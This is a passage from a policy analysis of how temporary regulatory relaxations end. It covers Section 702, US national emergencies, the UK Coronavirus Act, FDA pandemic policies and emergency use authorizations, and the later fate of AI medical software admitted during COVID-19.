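Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which intelligence agencies use to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, has a similar history of renewal. Congress added it in 2008 to give a legal basis to surveillance that had begun without court approval after the 2001 attacks, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It expired in June 2026. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that attempts at a temporary extension had failed, with members of both parties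 opposed.

The surveillance continued after the law expired. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a federal court authorises the collection once a year, and the agencies may continue until that authorisation runs out, even if the law lapses first. Companies must still hand over the data. Some lawmakers worried that companies would challenge this in court and stop cooperating in the meantime, though people on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

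By November 2026 Congress had still not renewed section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to revive it through the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took over, because the incoming Democratic majority would probably want to reform it. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), privacy advocates accused two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, of pushing for renewal in that period. Attaching the renewal to a must-pass bill makes a lapse less likely, because opponents would have to hold up the defence budget to stop it.

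An AI relaxation could lapse in the same incomplete way. If a law lets hospitals use untested software under one-year permits, and the law expires the day after the ministry issues them, hospitals can keep using the software for nearly another year. This may be sensible, because they need time to switch. But anyone who looked only at the expiry date would conclude that the rule had returned nearly a year before it did.

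### Emergencies that presidents renew each year

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to end old emergencies, having discovered in the early 1970s that four were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. The Act also requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end the emergency.

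More than 40 US national emergencies were still in force at the start of 2025, and President Trump declared several more that year. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Most provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, which helps explain why presidents keep them, because ending an emergency could also end the sanctions.

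The president can renew a national emergency with one short notice a year, and would lose the emergency powers without renewal. For decades, Congress ignored its duty to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. In 1983 it also lost its easiest way of ending one, when a Supreme Court ruling on a different law implied that Congress needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. When both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. Congress did end the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature.

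Israel has gone further. Kotler Hadari notes that the state of emergency declared in 1948 had been in force ever since, with the Knesset extending it each year. In both countries the emergency has an expiry date, but renewal has become routine and requires almost no new justification. A one-year limit on an AI relaxation would achieve little if the ministry that wanted the software could extend the relaxation by notice.

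### The UK Coronavirus Act 2020

Britain's main emergency law for the pandemic, the Coronavirus Act, ended more fully. Parliament passed it in about four days in March 2020, with a general expiry date two years later. Ministers could end provisions earlier or extend them. The House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions, and it voted to keep them each time.

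Some of the provisions relaxed checks. One would have let hospitals detain a patient for mental health treatment on the advice of one doctor instead of the two the law normally requires. The government never brought this into force in England and removed it in December 2020. Another let English councils suspend some of their duties to assess and meet people's care needs. Only a few councils used it, and it ended in July 2021. Before the two years were over, ministers also gave up the power to detain people who might be infectious.

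Most of the remaining provisions lapsed in March 2022, but ministers extended a few for six months, including some on inquests and on video links in courts. During that time Parliament passed the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, which made wider use of video and audio links in criminal courts permanent. By then the courts had relied on remote hearings for two years. In Israel, a temporary rule on remote hearings for detainees was supposed to last a few weeks, but the authorities extended it for a full year, according to Kotler Hadari.

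The British record fits the partial return that Higgs's account predicts, but it is weaker evidence that sunset clauses work. Ministers dropped several provisions early because they had hardly used them, and might have done so without an expiry date. The government also imposed most lockdown rules under a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date and remained in force.

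### What makes a review before expiry work

Molloy and colleagues argue that the failures of sunset clauses are mostly failures of review. If legislators examine a law carefully and decide to keep it, the clause has worked. On this view, which they take from Finn, a sunset clause should be judged by whether the expiry date produced better information and a serious debate, not by how many laws lapsed.

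Reviews of temporary emergency powers in Britain have often involved little debate or detailed information. Only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act, which let the government restrict suspects' movements without a trial. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to renew a later version of these powers for another five years. The first six-monthly debate on the Coronavirus Act was limited to 90 minutes. Ministers published reports on the Act every two months, but Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission complained that they contained little detail and left out the effects on equality and human rights.

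Molloy and colleagues want a sunset clause to state plainly what expires, when, and what must happen before anyone can extend it. The Canadian clause of 2001 set its deadline at the end of the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after December 31, 2006, a date few people outside Parliament could have worked out. They also want any extension to require a substantive review. Many clauses require only a vote, so legislators can renew a law without learning how it has worked. The report's foreword, by the political scientist Philip Norton, mentions one remedy, an independent reviewer whose report goes to the legislature.

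Such a reviewer needs data, which someone has to start collecting when the relaxation begins. Kotler Hadari quotes Bar-Siman-Tov's complaint that Knesset members sometimes receive the figures on the morning of the debate. Bar-Siman-Tov wants each temporary law to specify what data the government must collect and how often it must report. For predictive hospital software, the data might include the number of hospitals using each program, the version they run, how many deteriorating patients it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

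*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study by RAND Europe and the University of Potsdam for the Bertelsmann Foundation, reviewed the literature and the use of such clauses in nine countries and the European Union. It found that expiry dates and reviews had only limited effects in helping governments cut unnecessary regulation, but it did not calculate a renewal rate. An approaching expiry date mobilises the officials and interest groups who support a rule, while those who want fewer rules have no comparable allies. Most reviews also assess whether the rule achieves its purpose and pay little attention to what it costs businesses and citizens, which favours keeping it.

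A relaxation reverses the sides, so the companies and hospitals that benefit from it become its defenders. A review that covers only whether the relaxation achieved its purpose will tend to favour them, because the purpose was to get software into hospitals faster and it probably did. A review that also counts missed diagnoses might reach a different conclusion. But the defenders may face stronger opposition than Wegrich and colleagues found, because the agency that normally does the checking has an interest in resuming it.

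Sunset reviews can be useful even when they usually end in renewal. Baugus and Bose think that state legislatures value them mainly as a bargaining tool, since a board that might close has to listen. In a small and unscientific sample of 15 reviews, legislatures renewed five boards or laws largely unchanged, renewed seven with significant changes, abolished two and put off a decision on one. The threat of closure must be believable, and Texas made it believable by letting its dental board lapse. A legislature could likewise use an expiry date to make software companies hand over performance data in exchange for a one-year extension. But reviews cost money and attract lobbyists, and partly for those reasons, twelve states had given up the reviews by 1990.

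The conditional clause in Underhill and Ayres' experiment would go further, because the relaxation would end unless an evaluation showed that it worked. In one version they describe, a good result only allows the legislature to renew the law. In the other, the law continues automatically after a good result, and the legislature has to act to end it. The first version is safer for a relaxation, because a program that performed well during an epidemic may do worse once the patients change.

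Even a careful review of this kind would examine the relaxation as a whole. Suppose evaluators study ten programs that entered hospitals under it, and find that eight work well and two miss most of the patients they should flag. They might reasonably recommend extending the relaxation for another year because the average result is good. Hospitals could then legally keep using the two bad programs, unless the legislature had also required a decision on each product.

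## How US pandemic rules for devices and tests were ended, 2020 to 2026

The FDA relaxed its checks on medical devices during the pandemic mainly by choosing not to enforce some requirements (enforcement discretion) and by issuing emergency use authorizations (EUAs). Most of the enforcement discretion policies had ended by November 2023, six months after the public health emergency ended. The COVID-19 EUAs for devices and tests are due to end on December 26, 2026, more than three years later and nearly seven years after the first was issued.

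### The 72 guidance documents

From early 2020 the FDA issued more than 80 guidance documents on COVID-19, and said in most of them that they would last only as long as the public health emergency. When the government announced that it would let the emergency expire on May 11, 2023, the agency decided what to do with each of the 72 documents still in force. It published its decisions in the Federal Register that March (FDA 2023).

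| Plan in March 2023 | All documents | Documents from the FDA's device centre |
|---|---|---|
| End on May 11, 2023 | 22 | 2 |
| End on November 7, 2023, after a further 180 days | 22 | 15 |
| Revise and keep | 24 | 4 |
| Continue, because the document did not depend on the public health emergency | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 72 | 23 |

Many of the 72 documents had not relaxed anything. One dealt with returning refrigerated trucks to food deliveries after they had stored human remains, and others gave advice on clinical trial statistics. The device documents are a better sample for judging whether relaxations end, because most were enforcement policies. They covered ventilators, infusion pumps, imaging systems, equipment for reading pathology slides remotely, and digital products for treating psychiatric disorders.

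Excluding the two test policies that did not depend on the public health emergency, 17 of the remaining 21 device documents (81%) ended on one of the two dates. Only 21% of the American state boards and laws in the sunset reviews ended. But the health secretary had already extended the emergency about a dozen times, so the oldest policies had passed about a dozen expiry dates before they lapsed. Many of the policies were also no longer needed. FDA noted that some supply chains had stabilised, and few companies were likely to oppose ending a policy on emergency ventilators in 2023.

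The approaching expiry date made the agency review each document separately, using its own experience and comments the public had already submitted. The agency had considered extending five of the 22 documents that ended in May, including one on mammography standards. It let them expire because other guidance covered the same topics or because companies and clinics no longer relied on them.

### What became of the 24 documents the FDA kept

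According to *Revised guidance on Covid-19 symptom assessment incorporates new knowledge, adds flexibility* (Coe, 2024), the agency had dealt with all 24 by its deadline of November 7, 2023, although it postponed five instead of revising them. By late February 2024 it had updated four of the five and extended the last, on glass vials and stoppers for medicines, to August 2024.

Some of the documents FDA kept were not relaxations, such as advice on testing COVID-19 drugs, which remained useful because companies were still developing them. Some of the relaxations it kept also ended later. For example, FDA extended two policies that excused on-site food safety audits abroad, on the grounds that travel restrictions might still affect some foreign firms. It has since withdrawn both, as the trade magazine Quality Assurance & Food Safety reported.

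At least three of the four device policies in the group kept a relaxation in place after the emergency. The broadest covers remote patient monitoring equipment. A company that wants to sell a hospital blood pressure monitor for home use, or add a wireless connection to it, may need a new 510(k) clearance. In March 2020 the FDA stopped objecting when companies made limited changes of this kind without a new clearance. FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices Used to Support Patient Monitoring* (2023) removed the relaxation's expiry date.

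Under the permanent version, a change must not create undue risk or directly affect the algorithm that measures the patient's condition. The policy does not cover new alarms, remote control of the device, or a switch from prescription to over-the-counter sale. FDA dropped oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, from the list of eligible devices, but kept ECG software that people can buy without a prescription. To justify continuing the policy, FDA cited its experience since 2020, an assessment of benefits and risks, and the work that companies and the agency would save with fewer applications. It gave no figures on how the modified devices had performed, and it put the policy into force without first asking for public comment.

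A policy on high-risk devices also continued. Manufacturers normally need the FDA's approval before making a change that affects the safety or effectiveness of these devices. In 2020 the agency relaxed this requirement for some changes to design or manufacturing, so that companies could cope with supply problems and keep workers apart. DLA Piper (2023), a law firm, reported that new guidance replaced the pandemic policy on November 2, 2023. Al-Faruque (2023), in *This Week at FDA*, described the new guidance as an extension of the earlier policy, meant to prevent shortages.

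For some thermometers, the agency went further and changed the regulation. It had relaxed its policy on electronic thermometers in April 2020, when airports and hospitals were buying them in large numbers. In November 2023 it continued that policy and proposed to exempt certain models from 510(k) review, except those that measure temperature continuously or by thermal imaging. Nobody commented during the 60-day comment period, and the agency made the exemption final in June 2025 (FDA, 2025). The agency can withdraw the remote monitoring policy with another guidance document, but it would have to change a regulation to restore review for these thermometers.

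This is the partial return that Higgs's account predicts. A permanent exemption is not necessarily a failure of oversight. Thermometers are simple, and most users can check a suspicious reading with a second thermometer. The change was also far narrower than the 84 exemptions HHS proposed in January 2021 and later withdrew.

### EUAs after the public health emergency

The EUAs lasted longer because they rested on separate declarations. The health secretary issued four in early 2020, covering tests from February 4, respirators from March 2, other medical devices from March 24, and drugs and vaccines from March 27. All four depended on a determination that COVID-19 was a public health emergency. On March 15, 2023, eight weeks before the public health emergency expired, the secretary amended that determination to also cover "a significant potential for" such an emergency, so the declarations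 could then rest on the risk of one.

The FDA continued to issue EUAs for tests. FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID-19* (2026) lists one from June 2024 for Healgen's combined COVID-19 and influenza test, and another from February 2025 for a similar test from Aptitude Medical Systems. For each, the agency had to conclude that there was no adequate, approved and available alternative, although it had by then cleared other COVID-19 tests through ordinary review. The agency can use judgement in applying this condition, since an approved test may be hard to obtain or unsuitable for some settings.

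On June 29, 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that circumstances no longer justified the four declarations. The three for devices and tests end 180 days later, on December 26, 2026, and the one for drugs and vaccines ends on June 29, 2027. According to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), the department explained that approved COVID-19 treatments were now broadly available.

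That reason does not explain the timing very well. Several treatments had full approval by mid-2023, and whether a drug is available has little effect on whether a test or a ventilator still needs an EUA. A likelier explanation is that the declarations, unlike the public health emergency, had no expiry date to force a decision.

Two of the device documents from 2023, the FDA's policies on COVID-19 tests and on viral mutations, will also end on the December date. They had previously depended on the public health emergency, but in January 2023 the FDA tied them to the declaration for tests instead. This change alone will have extended them by more than three and a half years.

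### The transition policy, step by step

A sudden return to the normal rules could have caused shortages, including of hospital equipment, so in March 2023 the FDA published two transition plans. One covers devices it had allowed by not enforcing certain rules, and the other covers devices with emergency use authorizations (EUAs). Both give manufacturers 180 days to make the transition. The FDA had made several changes to its drafts, but RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported that it kept the 180-day period.

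The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) divided the transition into three phases. From May 11, 2023, manufacturers were to report adverse events if they were not already doing so. In the second phase, which began ninety days later, they were to register with the agency and list their devices. The FDA also wanted manufacturers of certain reusable life-supporting equipment, such as ventilators, to notify it of their plans during this phase. The enforcement policies ended on November 7, and from then on manufacturers had to meet all the normal requirements.

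The plan for EUAs has no phases and relies on the advance notice that the declarations will end. It works as follows for devices that need ordinary review:

1. The health secretary publishes the notice and the end date.
2. The manufacturer decides whether to go on selling the device. If so, it submits the appropriate application, such as a 510(k), a De Novo request or an application for premarket approval.
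3. The FDA checks whether the application is complete enough to review and, if it is, accepts it. Acceptance is not a judgement that the device works.
4. On the end date the EUA stops having effect. If the FDA has accepted the application but not yet decided on it, the agency does not intend to object to continued distribution.
5. The FDA makes its decision. A device that passes stays on the market under the normal rules. One that fails loses the protection of the transition policy.

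Suppose two companies sell home tests under EUAs. The FDA accepts the first company's application on December 18, 2026, and the second company's on December 28. In January, the first company can still sell its test while the FDA finishes reviewing the application, but the second company cannot, even though its test may well be better.

Requiring an accepted application prevents companies from staying on the market by submitting a few incomplete pages. But the policy replaces one relaxation with a smaller one. After December 26, a test with an accepted application can stay on sale without an EUA or a clearance until the FDA finishes its review, because the agency has chosen not to object. The FDA has not promised to review EUA devices faster than its usual targets, so a rush of applications in December could keep some products in this position for months.

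Manufacturers that stop selling a device must also decide what to do about the units customers already have. Healthcare Packaging reported that the agency clarified its advice on this in response to comments on the draft plans. Hospitals may keep some reusable equipment with only new labelling, so the policy is much less reliable at forcing a review of devices already in hospitals than of those companies still want to sell.

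### Counting clearances and revocations

The FDA publishes what happened to devices with COVID-19 EUAs in separate lists. It has one page for COVID-19 tests that have passed ordinary review, several for current EUAs and others for revoked ones. To count how many of the devices had gained ordinary authorization, lost their EUA or still held one in late 2026, a researcher has to match these lists product by product and allow for changes of name, owner or design.

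The ordinary route has worked in individual cases. Aptitude obtained 510(k) clearance for its Metrix COVID-19 tests in September 2026, three months before the end date (Carter, 2026, *Aptitude gets FDA 510(k) clearance for Metrix Covid-19 Tests*). An approaching end date gives companies that want to keep selling a test a strong reason to finish their applications. For most of the preceding six years, the only legal pressure to do so was the possibility that the government would set such a date.

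The FDA has revoked emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for COVID-19 tests a few at a time. Five notices listed by frtracker.app, a site that follows the Federal Register, revoked nine EUAs between late 2024 and January 2026. A revocation does not necessarily mean that a test failed, because a manufacturer can ask for one when it has stopped making the test or replaced it with a cleared version. An EUA may also remain in force for a test that nobody has sold for years.

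Devices that entered use through enforcement discretion are even harder to count, because many never had an authorization of their own. Three years after issuing its first enforcement discretion policy for the pandemic, FDA hoped its phased plan would help it "better understand the landscape" of devices its policies covered. The agency could say exactly when each policy ended, but not how many products had relied on it. These records also don't track use, so they don't show whether a cleared device is being used or whether a hospital still uses one whose EUA has ended.

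### The respirators that lost their authorization in 2021

Respirators went through the whole cycle early. These tightly fitting masks filter out fine particles, and health workers wear them when treating patients with airborne infections. American hospitals normally need models approved by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal institute for workplace safety research. One approved type, the N95, must stop at least 95% of the particles used in its test.

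In March 2020 hospitals were running out of respirators. On March 24 the FDA issued an emergency use authorization (EUA) for imported disposable respirators that lacked NIOSH approval but met the standards of certain other countries. China, the largest producer, was not one of those countries, so on April 3 the FDA issued a separate EUA for Chinese models. Manufacturers could qualify in several ways, including by submitting results from an independent test laboratory.

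NIOSH then tested respirator samples itself, and many filtered much less than 95%. On May 7 the FDA stopped authorizing respirators based on laboratory reports and removed most of the Chinese manufacturers from its list. By then, health workers had been wearing some of these respirators for weeks. In October the FDA stopped adding new Chinese models.

By the spring of 2021 American respirator production had recovered. The FDA first urged hospitals to return to approved respirators and to stop decontaminating disposable ones for reuse. At the end of June it announced that it was revoking the EUAs for respirators without NIOSH approval, effective July 6, a little over 15 months after the first EUA. The EUAs for decontamination systems have also been revoked. The declaration that allowed such EUAs stayed in force, so the agency could have issued new ones if supplies had run short again.

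Several things made this ending easier than most. NIOSH had kept approving respirators throughout the crisis, so hospitals had something to switch to. Once approved models were plentiful, the FDA could no longer easily conclude that there was no adequate alternative. NIOSH's tests had also given the FDA evidence about specific products within weeks. Hospitals throw disposable respirators away, so they only had to order a different model next time. Predictive software is harder to stop using, because a hospital has to remove it from its computer systems and change how staff work.

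The case also shows that regulators can review products already in use before they restore a rule. The FDA removed the worst-performing products 14 months before it ended the relaxation.

### A comparison with drugs

*Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* (Edo, Kawano and Maeda, 2024) traced the 23 medicines that received a COVID-19 EUA between December 2019 and July 2023.

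| Status on July 31, 2023 | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully approved | 5 | 22% |
| Still on an EUA | 13 | 57% |
| EUA revoked or discontinued | 5 | 22% |

More than half were still on emergency terms nearly three months after the public health emergency ended. Some had been in use only briefly, so their manufacturers may not have had time to finish gathering the evidence needed for approval. The count also ends almost three years before Kennedy set an end date, and some of the 13 may have changed status since.

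The FDA withdrew several antibody treatments because new variants of the virus evaded them, so a revocation does not necessarily mean that a drug never worked. A device can lose its value in a similar way, since a test that targets one part of the virus may miss a variant in which that part has changed. The agency had a separate policy on mutations for this reason.

Edo and colleagues also compared the American system with those of other countries. The European Union granted conditional marketing authorisations, which, unlike EUAs, are a form of approval. By July 2023 it had authorised 14 of the same 23 drugs. Companies must renew these authorisations every year, so each product is reviewed annually, but the approval can continue after the emergency. In the United States, a product could stay on an EUA for six years, but all the remaining EUAs of one kind then end together.

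### Earlier emergencies that are still open

The decision to end the COVID-19 declarations is unusual. FDA still lists current EUAs for seven threats on which the government had acted before 2020. One is anthrax, for which the agency authorized the mass distribution of an antibiotic in 2011. Other arrangements replaced that authorization in 2016, but FDA's page still describes its termination as a future event. The table lists the other six threats.

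| Threat | EUA declaration | Products still listed with an EUA |
|---|---|---|
| H7N9 influenza | April 2013 | 3 tests |
| Middle East respiratory syndrome | May 2013 | 2 tests |
| Ebola | August 2014 | 8 tests |
| Zika | February 2016 | 14 tests |
| Nerve agents and certain insecticides | April 2017 | 1 injector |
| Severe bleeding in combat | July 2018 | 2 plasma products |

Zika tests show most clearly what happens when emergency terms have no end date. In 2019 and 2020, four antibody tests first used under EUAs passed ordinary review, one of them in a slightly different version. Fourteen other tests are still under EUAs ten years after the emergency declaration. Most of their manufacturers probably see no reason to pay for a full application, because few Americans now need a Zika test.

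Keeping such authorizations open does little harm if hardly anyone uses the products, and it could save weeks in a new outbreak. The FDA has also prepared for the next emergency by finalising guidance on how manufacturers should validate tests for new pathogens. RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs* describes a shorter list of required tests. But the FDA can also use an old declaration to authorize new products. The government declared in September 2022 that mpox justified emergency authorization of tests. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 a Roche test received an EUA under that declaration to detect mpox, herpes and syphilis from a single swab. It was the first rapid point-of-care test for active syphilis to gain any FDA authorization.

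The FDA's emergency use authorizations (EUAs) for drugs, tests and respirators in the 2009 influenza pandemic ended in June 2010, about 14 months after the first declarations. By law, EUA declarations then expired after one year unless the health secretary renewed them. Congress removed that limit in March 2013. The limit may not be why the influenza authorizations ended, because the end of that pandemic was unusually clear. But the declarations for H7N9, Middle East respiratory syndrome, Ebola and Zika all came after the change, and none of them has ended.

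## What happened to AI medical software admitted under pandemic rules

The FDA's list of miscellaneous COVID-19 EUAs includes four products that rely on machine learning: ELEFT, two programs that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate, and an armband that screens people for signs of infection. All four were still on the list in March 2026, and their EUAs end on December 26 with the rest. Developers released or modified other AI products during the pandemic without authorization, because the FDA had stopped enforcing some of its rules for imaging software.

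### The evidence behind the four EUAs

ELEFT was heading for ordinary review before the pandemic. Eko had developed it with the Mayo Clinic, and MedTech Dive reported that the previous December the FDA had given it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review. Clinicians could not easily judge its test results, because FDA's *Emergency Use of the ELEFT During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) contains no accuracy figures and warns only that the program can miss weak hearts and flag healthy ones.

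CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, runs on hospital servers and monitors adults in intensive care. It analyses vital signs, laboratory results, medication and nursing assessments, and warns staff if a patient is likely to need a breathing tube within eight hours. A second model predicts hemodynamic instability, defined as the need for drugs to support blood pressure or the heart. CLEW built the models using records from 2017 or earlier from seven intensive care units in Massachusetts. It tested them on records from seven units elsewhere, and no patient in either set had COVID-19.

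According to FDA's *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the program flagged 53.7% of the patients who went on to need a breathing tube. Only 4.7% of those it flagged needed one, so each correct warning came with about 20 false ones. The other model did better, with 56.9% and 18.5% on the same measures. Few patients need a breathing tube in any eight-hour period, so even a good program would raise many false alarms. Still, FDA's letter authorizing CLEWICU (2020) oddly listed a lower false alarm rate among the program's likely benefits.

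The first version of these figures was wrong. A week after receiving the EUA, CLEW told the FDA about corrections to its validation testing, and the agency accepted new tables on June 30 (FDA, 2020). At the time of authorization, MedTech Dive had reported that 5.5% of the patients flagged for respiratory failure needed a breathing tube. The corrected figure of 4.7% is only slightly lower, but a hospital that installed the program immediately would have relied on the uncorrected one.

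COViage, from the Californian company Dascena, makes similar predictions from much less information, using only a patient's age, sex and five vital signs. Dascena tested it on patients with COVID-19 at three hospitals. FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* gives the results as percentages with confidence intervals, so readers can estimate how many patients were tested.

| Result of the breathing test | Needed a ventilator | Did not need one |
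|---|---|---|
| COViage flagged the patient as high risk | 18 | 79 |
| COViage did not | 7 | 82 |

About 13% of the patients in the test needed a ventilator, compared with 19% of those COViage flagged and 8% of those it did not. Its flags therefore helped predict who would need a ventilator, but not by much. Because only 25 patients needed one, the share of such patients that COViage would catch in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 90%.

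COViage makes one prediction per hospital stay and never updates it. A patient who arrives on Monday with normal vital signs and is labeled "Not High Risk" still has that label on Thursday, even if they have been getting worse since Tuesday. FDA's *Emergency Use of the COViage System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes the risk of missing a deteriorating patient as low, on the grounds that the program sends no negative alerts. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the "Not High Risk" label, which 7 of the 25 ventilated patients in the test would have received.

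The Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor is an armband with light sensors that measure blood flow for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model then checks the measurements for patterns that suggest problems such as blood clotting too easily, which is common in COVID-19. FDA reported that, in a study of 467 people without symptoms, 69 of whom were infected, the device flagged 98.6% of the infected people and correctly passed 94.5% of the others.

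These figures are far better than those of the two hospital programs, but 15% of the people in the study had the virus. In a school of 1,000 where only ten pupils are infected, an armband this accurate will flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 54 uninfected pupils. That many false alarms may be acceptable in a first screen that leads to a proper test. The FDA allowed the armband only as a second check, in places already taking people's temperatures.

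### Which tools went on to ordinary review

| Product | EUA issued | Evidence for the EUA | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEFT (Eko, later Anumana) | May 2020 | Comparison with heart ultrasound | Still on the EUA list in March 2026. The FDA cleared a similar Anumana product in September 2023 |
| CLEWICU (CLEW Medical) | May 2020 | Past records from seven intensive care units, without COVID-19 patients | Still on the list. The FDA had cleared the hemodynamic model by February 2021, but no clearance of the respiratory model is known |
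| COViage (Dascena) | September 2020 | Past records of COVID-19 patients at three hospitals | Still on the list, with no known clearance |
| COVID Plus Monitor (Tiger Tech) | March 2021 | Hospital study of 467 people, and a school study | Still on the list, with no known clearance |

"No known clearance" is a weaker claim than "never cleared", because a company can rename a product or sell it to another firm, and a clearance under the new name is easy to miss. A reused name can also cause confusion. Eko now sells a different program called ELEFT, which uses heart sounds as well as an ECG, according to AccessGUDID's *ELEFT (Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool)*. Someone searching for the 2020 ELEFT could easily find the newer program and conclude that the 2020 one had passed review.

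Anumana's cleared product does the same job as the original ELEFT, according to *ECG-AI LEF*, an entry in the federal device database AccessGUDID. Dharma (2023), in *Anumana’s ECG-AI LEF device receives clearance to detect LEF*, reported that the company validated it on 16,000 patients. FDA received the application on September 5, 2023, and cleared the product 23 days later. The two programs may share most of their code, but a hospital that installed ELEFT in 2020 does not automatically have the cleared version.

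CLEW obtained its clearance faster, eight months after the EUA. CLEW (2021) announced that the FDA had cleared CLEWICU to predict hemodynamic instability, the first clearance of its kind. The hemodynamic model had the better results in the original test. If the program's respiratory model never gained clearance, it has remained on emergency terms for more than six years.

An EUA depends on there being no adequate alternative, so the clearances also raise the question of whether the remaining EUAs were still justified. In February 2021 the FDA cleared a program for predicting hemodynamic instability, which COViage also predicts, and in September 2023 it cleared one that did what ELEFT does. The agency could reasonably argue that COViage was different because it covers patients outside intensive care. The case for keeping ELEFT's EUA after 2023 is much weaker. But the FDA can choose whether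 to revoke an EUA, and it left both in place.

It is unclear what became of COViage. Dascena changed its chief executive in July 2021, and Chief Healthcare Executive's *Dascena aims to stand out in artificial intelligence* reports that the company was by then also working on kidney injury and internal bleeding. The armband has probably fallen out of use without any decision by the FDA, because few schools or workplaces still check temperatures at the door. If so, the relaxation ended in practice while the emergency permission stayed in place.

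Four products are too few to estimate how often emergency AI tools go on to ordinary review, but their histories suggest how it happens. The companies that made ELEFT and CLEWICU wanted to keep selling in the same market, and they applied for review when it suited them. Nothing in an EUA required the makers of the other two products to apply.

The FDA waived its quality-system rules for the hospital programs CLEWICU and COViage, but it required both companies to use their software licences to track every hospital that received a copy, and to show the FDA these records on request. The agency could therefore check in January 2027 whether any hospital was still running COViage, which would be impossible for most products it admitted through enforcement discretion.

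### Imaging software and the policy of April 2020

The FDA's enforcement policy for imaging systems, issued in April 2020, let companies add COVID-19 features to their image-analysis software without a new 510(k) clearance. A company whose software already looked for tumours on chest scans might add a feature that marked the cloudy patches typical of COVID-19 pneumonia.

An added feature like this could be riskier than it seems. The FDA would have reviewed the original program for one task, and a program that finds tumours well may not find pneumonia well. In early 2020 there were also few scans of COVID-19 patients for training or testing software. However, a radiologist still read each scan, and many radiologists would have welcomed help with such a new virus.

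The policy ended in November 2023 along with most of the other device policies, so the rule returned about three and a half years after the FDA relaxed it. It is much harder to tell whether anyone reviewed the added features, because there is no list of them to compare with later clearances.

### The proposal of January 2021

While the policy was still in force, the US health department, HHS, tried to make this relaxation and several others permanent. In May 2020, President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to review the standards they had relaxed during the pandemic and identify which relaxations would help the economy recover if made permanent. HHS published its response for medical devices on January 15, 2021, five days before the administration left office.

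HHS found that 13 of the FDA's pandemic enforcement policies covered 221 types of device, 184 of which would normally need 510(k) clearance. Staff then searched for each type's code in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports, and counted the reports from November 2010 to November 2020. HHS published the results in a Federal Register notice.

| Reports in MAUDE | Device types |
|---|---|
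| None in ten years | 35 |
| Some before the emergency, but none after it began | 43 |
| At least one after the emergency began, but fewer than 100 in total | 32 |
| 120 or more | 74 |
| Total | 184 |

HHS immediately exempted seven types of medical glove and proposed to exempt another 84 device types, 83 in class II and one that the FDA had never classified. Thirty-four of the 84 had no reports at all, and for the other 50, HHS required only that nobody had reported a death. The 84 included a home ventilator and several types of radiology AI, some that look for suspected cancers or fractures and others that triage scans by moving urgent ones to the front of the queue.

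HHS argued that the high cost of review protects established companies from new competitors. It cited a 2010 industry survey in which companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at $31 million, including more than $4 million for clearance. HHS acknowledged that the companies surveyed were probably working on unusually innovative products, but said that even if they had overstated the cost tenfold, clearance would still cost about $400,000. Another report put the cost of preparing and submitting an application at $100,000.

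The cost argument is serious because a small company may be unable to afford $400,000, and patients lose out if a useful product never reaches them. But cost is a reason to drop a check only if the check achieves little, and HHS's only evidence of that was the counts from MAUDE.

### Why few reports do not show that a device is safe or accurate

HHS presented the pandemic as a natural experiment, comparing reports of device problems from several years when devices needed review with reports from several months when they did not. The comparison fails because HHS counted reports by type of device, without separating devices reviewed before the pandemic from those that companies had introduced or changed without review. Most devices in use in 2020 had presumably been reviewed, so the reports from the pandemic months were mostly about reviewed devices.

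The second period was also far too short to detect a change in the rate of reports. Electronic stethoscopes, for example, had two reports in the nine years before the emergency and none in its first ten months. The earlier rate would produce about 0.2 reports in ten months, so the chance of seeing none was above 80% even if the rate had not changed.

HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021, under a new administration, and listed further problems with it in the Federal Register. Users do not report every incident, and MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so a low count of reports may only mean that few hospitals have the device. HHS had also ignored recalls. For 50 of the device types, it had looked only for deaths and missed many injuries and malfunctions. One type had no reported deaths but 52 reports of injury and 13 of malfunction.

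For AI software, the most important objection concerns accuracy. The law allows the FDA to exempt a type of device only if review is unnecessary to assure both safety and effectiveness, but adverse event reports contain little information about effectiveness. The withdrawal notice gives ECG machines and seizure monitors as examples of devices whose wrong readings may never appear in MAUDE.

Suppose two programs each read 10,000 mammograms, 50 of which show cancer. The first program finds 45 of the cancers and the second finds 35. The ten additional patients whose cancer the second program misses get an apparently normal result. When a doctor diagnoses one of them two years later, nobody may think to check whether a program had read the earlier scan, so MAUDE could contain no reports about either program.

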